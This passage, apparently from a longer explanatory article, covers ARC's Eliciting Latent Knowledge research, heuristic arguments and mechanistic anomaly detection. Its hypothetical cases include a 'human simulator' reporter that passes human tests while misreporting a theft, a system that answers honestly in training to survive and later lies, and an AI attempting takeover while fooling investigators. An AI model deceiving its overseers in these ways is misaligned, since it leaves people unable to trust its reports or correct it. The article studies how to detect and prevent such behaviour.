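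The remaining difficulty is that people may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge because that knowledge helped to predict the videos. People learn by weighing arguments, making observations and running experiments, and even with tireless assistants they accept only changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second system might well take much more computation to train.

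A competitive method can use only a little more computation than training the predictor took. If teaching people everything the predictor knows would take far more than that, they can't learn some of it. A reporter could then answer as the best-informed person within that limit would. Even if no debater lied or hid an error, the reporter would pass every test that people and their assistants could devise and still say that the diamond was safe when an attack relied on the knowledge people lacked.

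The argument depends on gradient descent being more efficient than human science at learning some important things. Christiano and colleagues said only that this was plausible, and they conceded in a footnote that the counterexample would fail if someone showed that people doing science could learn whatever gradient descent can. A plausible story was enough under their worst-case standard. But judging whether debate will work in practice requires knowing how large the difference in efficiency is, and the AlphaFold comparison offers only an intuition about that.

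In *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022), a reader was surprised that the only counterexample to debate and amplification was the amount of computation they need, rather than a lack of robustness. The reader found it hard to see why someone guarding a diamond would care about competing on computation. This reading seems correct, since the argument doesn't show that debate would fail no matter how much computation it used. Christiano and his colleagues cared about computation because they feared that if systems with incomprehensible plans turned out to be very effective, someone would build them despite the risk. A world able to prevent that could use slower methods that need more computation.

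Imitative generalization might close the gap, since people would adopt the best model that a search could find within the same budget. Christiano and colleagues again assumed that it worked and found the same mismatch of concepts, because the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". They compared this to aliens handing people the code for a simulation of our universe. People might work out how the code corresponds to familiar objects much faster than they could have written it, perhaps in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. But nobody could say in general how to recognize the right match, and a naive search for one could produce a human simulator again.

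They didn't expect a real AI system to represent the world purely in terms of atoms. They worried more about systems like today's language models, in which researchers recognize only some of the internal structure.

### Penalizing the wrong reporter

If both reporters give the same answers in training, training might still favour the honest one because of how it works inside. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty for complexity should favour the translator. But as AI systems grow, the human model stays the same size, while the translation can become so long that imitating a person would be simpler. To count the people in a room, for example, the translator might have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to people.

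A penalty for computation time looks more promising, because the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But if the predictor is large enough, even looking up those inferences is slow, and the training examples may not include puzzles hard enough to slow the simulator down. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, and they couldn't rule out that a clever set of training examples would make honesty the faster policy.

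They also considered rewarding a reporter for answering before the predictor has computed the final video, since a translator needs only the predictor's information about the diamond. But suppose a skilled robber first rigs the camera and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people watching will believe the diamond is still there whether or not it is stolen. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore answer before a translator can, and its answer is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

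### The worst case, the odds and the prize

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that existing training methods might produce honest reporters, or that the problem might arise only in systems far more capable than people. In the second case, developers could use debate to train weaker systems, which could then help solve the rest of the alignment problem. But they argued that a method that works for human-level AI systems might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. By studying the worst case, developers would also learn what to watch for and how far they could trust debate. Their advice for anyone who had to deal with a powerful AI system immediately included pushing debate and amplification as far as possible.

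Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture. The ELK report ended more optimistically than its failed proposals might suggest, because several of the penalties had at least weakened the simplest counterexample. It expressed hope that by the end of 2022 there would be either significant progress or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

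ARC also invited other people to try. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, even if the judges then thought of a new one that broke it. In a first round, eight people shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The response shows that there were many ideas ARC hadn't yet ruled out, but no entry earned the $50,000 maximum.

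The Longterm Wiki, an unvetted reference site, still listed ELK as unsolved in February 2026. Progress on debate doesn't necessarily bring a solution closer. Barnes wrote that even the protocol she hoped for in 2025 wouldn't achieve full ELK, because models may know things without having an argument for them that a person could understand.

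## Why ARC then turned to heuristic arguments

The ELK report's top candidate solution was to examine why a model's predictions are consistent with each other. By November 2022, ARC was working on little else. Christiano explained the plan, joint work with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first explain why a model behaves as it does on data they trust, then flag any new case in which the same behaviour arises for a different reason.

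### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Suppose that in every trusted example from the SmartVault, the cameras show a diamond because there is one. In the predictor's output, millions of pixels then form a diamond, views from different cameras agree, and the same diamond persists from frame to frame. Christiano wanted an explanation of how these particular weights, given these inputs, produce this very specific pattern, beyond the fact that the predictor was trained to get it right. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays put.

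If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms didn't stay put. Even a perfect atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly. Normally the atoms keep their places because small disturbances can't move them far. In this case, someone engineered a huge disturbance to end in the same arrangement. If a robber could somehow keep the diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thought it plausible to define that as not stealing it.

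This avoids having to train a reporter and hope that it becomes a direct translator. It also avoids having to find the predictor's variable for "diamond", because the normal cause of the camera images stands in for it. Christiano hoped that the method would also catch a system that answers honestly in training only in order to survive, and later lies when that serves its goals. The lies would come from a different mechanism than the honest answers, even if both used the same parts of the network.

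### A weaker standard than proof

The plan needs a precise notion of explanation, and proof is too demanding a standard. Christiano didn't expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a complicated predictor, that a diamond present now will probably be there a moment later. A proof has to rule out every hidden correlation that could undermine the conclusion. But mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make that kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

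They start from a default. If nobody has pointed out a relation between two quantities X and Y, assume that

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y],

where E is the expected value, or average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The assumption is provisional, and anyone who notices a relation can overturn it. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated essentially the same principle in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues claimed no novelty for it.

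Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 14 when N is 1,000,000. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 5,200 pairs below a million.

But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. This raises the estimate to about 10,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers it again. If the two numbers were unrelated, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact, out of every three consecutive values of n, one makes n a multiple of 3 and another makes n + 2 a multiple of 3, so the chance is only 1/3. That is 3/4 of 4/9, so the estimate falls to about 7,900.

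The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is now close, but this is partly luck. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes reduce it to about 6,900, which is 32% above the starting point but further from the true count than the previous estimate. The remaining gap arises because the first step used the density of primes near a million for the whole range, and smaller numbers are prime more often. Using 1/ln n at each n, with all the divisibility corrections, gives about 8,250. That is within 1% of the true count, an error that would be unremarkable if twin primes were scattered at random.

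A heuristic estimate can also be completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, even though one of the two numbers is always even. A less obvious failure concerns the equation a³ + b³ = c³. The simple heuristic implies that it almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none, because of a special relation between large and small solutions that was hard to find. Christiano and colleagues still thought the method applied widely. After sampling from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them.

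### What an estimator should do

A proof checker reads a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or stays agnostic. Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that reads a quantity X and a set of arguments and always returns a number, Ẽ(X). It has to accept several arguments at once because any of them may need revising in the light of another. They listed six properties it should have:

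- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) when the arguments are the same.
- Proofs count. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever else the estimator reads.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

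They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of these were informal, since nobody had defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related.

Simple candidates fail quickly. One takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2.

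Another candidate works through a logic circuit one gate at a time and treats each gate's inputs as independent. In a small example with three input bits, it puts the chance that the output is 1 at 47% instead of the correct 25%, because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate version tracks chosen correlations, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. That seems to violate the requirement to respect proofs, since it is easy to prove that a probability can't be negative.

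Later work refined the list. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studied additivity and respect for proofs in circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

### What changes from debate

In debate, the argument has to end in something a person can judge. A heuristic argument is a formal object that a program evaluates, and no human has to follow it. Christiano later illustrated this with a chess-playing network. An explanation of the network should let people calculate how often it will win from a given position with less computation than playing out the games, but it would not let them explain the rules of chess to another person.

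This removes the limit that human-checkable argument trees place on debate, but Christiano's anomaly-detection post gives ELK as the motive and never mentions debate or obfuscated arguments. The closest thing to a link in the 2022 paper is a comparison with interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier. Christiano and colleagues objected that such systems often need extraordinarily powerful provers. They hoped that heuristic estimators would work for realistic provers, though with much weaker guarantees. Barnes and Christiano had found the same problem with debaters in 2020, but it is an inference that this led to the work on heuristic arguments.

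Using an algorithm as the judge doesn't get rid of misleading arguments either. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing that their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is really −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expected that anyone looking for misleading arguments would usually find some. Unlike obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step, these can mislead through the choice of what to prove, even when every step is sound.

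### Telling one reason from another

A real network may have thousands of mechanisms that keep a diamond on screen, and some training examples may involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano proposed assuming that tampering accounts for at most a small share, ε, of the behaviour in training. The detector would flag a new case if any partial explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour fails to cover that case.

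This rule is cautious enough to raise false alarms. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond on screen and ε is one in a billion, the detector can leave out any one of them, so it would flag ordinary cases. Christiano thought this problem was manageable. He worried more about new kinds of good behaviour. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence that stops a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector may flag it just as it would flag a hacked camera.

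He suggested fixing this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the defence stops a thief, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. Tampering produces the same readings without that common cause. The detector could therefore look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

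Christiano also encouraged experiments on existing models. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, a detector might try to tell whether the language model lacks the correct answer or is predicting that the character wouldn't know it. Tests of anomaly detection outside ARC have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported good performance on many tasks, but its mechanistic detectors didn't consistently beat simpler ones that used only a network's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which tested language models on deliberately altered datasets, concluded that the technique may be adequate for low-stakes uses but needs advances before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones. Neither study used the heuristic explanations ARC wanted, because nobody could yet produce them for such models.

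### Does every surprise have an explanation?

Christiano wrote in 2022 that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and might well be impossible. ARC later split this problem into two questions, whether good explanations exist and whether anyone can find them with reasonable effort.

On the first question, ARC built on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because it would be an outrageous coincidence if the digits departed from that pattern for no reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* set out to formalize this idea for computations. The resulting conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Some of these circuits never turn an input ending in a certain number of zeros into an output ending in that many zeros, a property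 that a random circuit would almost never have.

The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a short piece of advice that a fast checker will accept, while for nearly all random circuits the checker will reject any advice. The advice only has to point to something unusual about the circuit, not prove that the property holds. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. But even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

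### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now compares the compute its methods need with that of sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output, which runs the network on many random inputs. ARC wants estimators that work from the weights and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, online by June 2026, illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating how many numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks a thousand of them and finds 520, sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. An estimator of ARC's kind starts with a guess of about half and treats the numbers as unrelated, so the check corrects its guess for those thousand numbers only, and the total stays almost exactly at 50%. This caution matters if a model might behave well on every input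 people test but badly on a rare one they don't.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any level of accuracy, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. ARC has built one for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network. The estimator carries a statistical summary of the activations from each layer to the next. Winer (2026) reported in a September talk, *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons*, that for sufficiently wide networks the estimator needs substantially less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

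Those networks are untrained, so their weights are random. A trained network contains structure that makes the default assumptions fail, and ARC has to explain this structure. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet do so even for the simplest networks. He said it would be "a huge milestone" to explain the AlgZoo models, tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

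ARC also faces a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

ARC originally wanted heuristic arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which has since become an optional part of its plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The main plan is now to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

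The ELK problem comes up here too. Christiano suggested using an estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. He wrote that to handle that case, researchers will still need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

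### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano left this research for several years to work in government. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to design and run tests of advanced models. By August 2026 he had returned to ARC as executive director (*Returning to ARC*), while still advising the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one day a week. In September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations in his government role. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

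Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks this could happen if, for example, people can no longer tell whether their AI assistants are identifying real threats or raising false alarms. A debate judge faced with a possibly obfuscated argument is in much the same position, though Christiano doesn't mention debate there.

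Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network was. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
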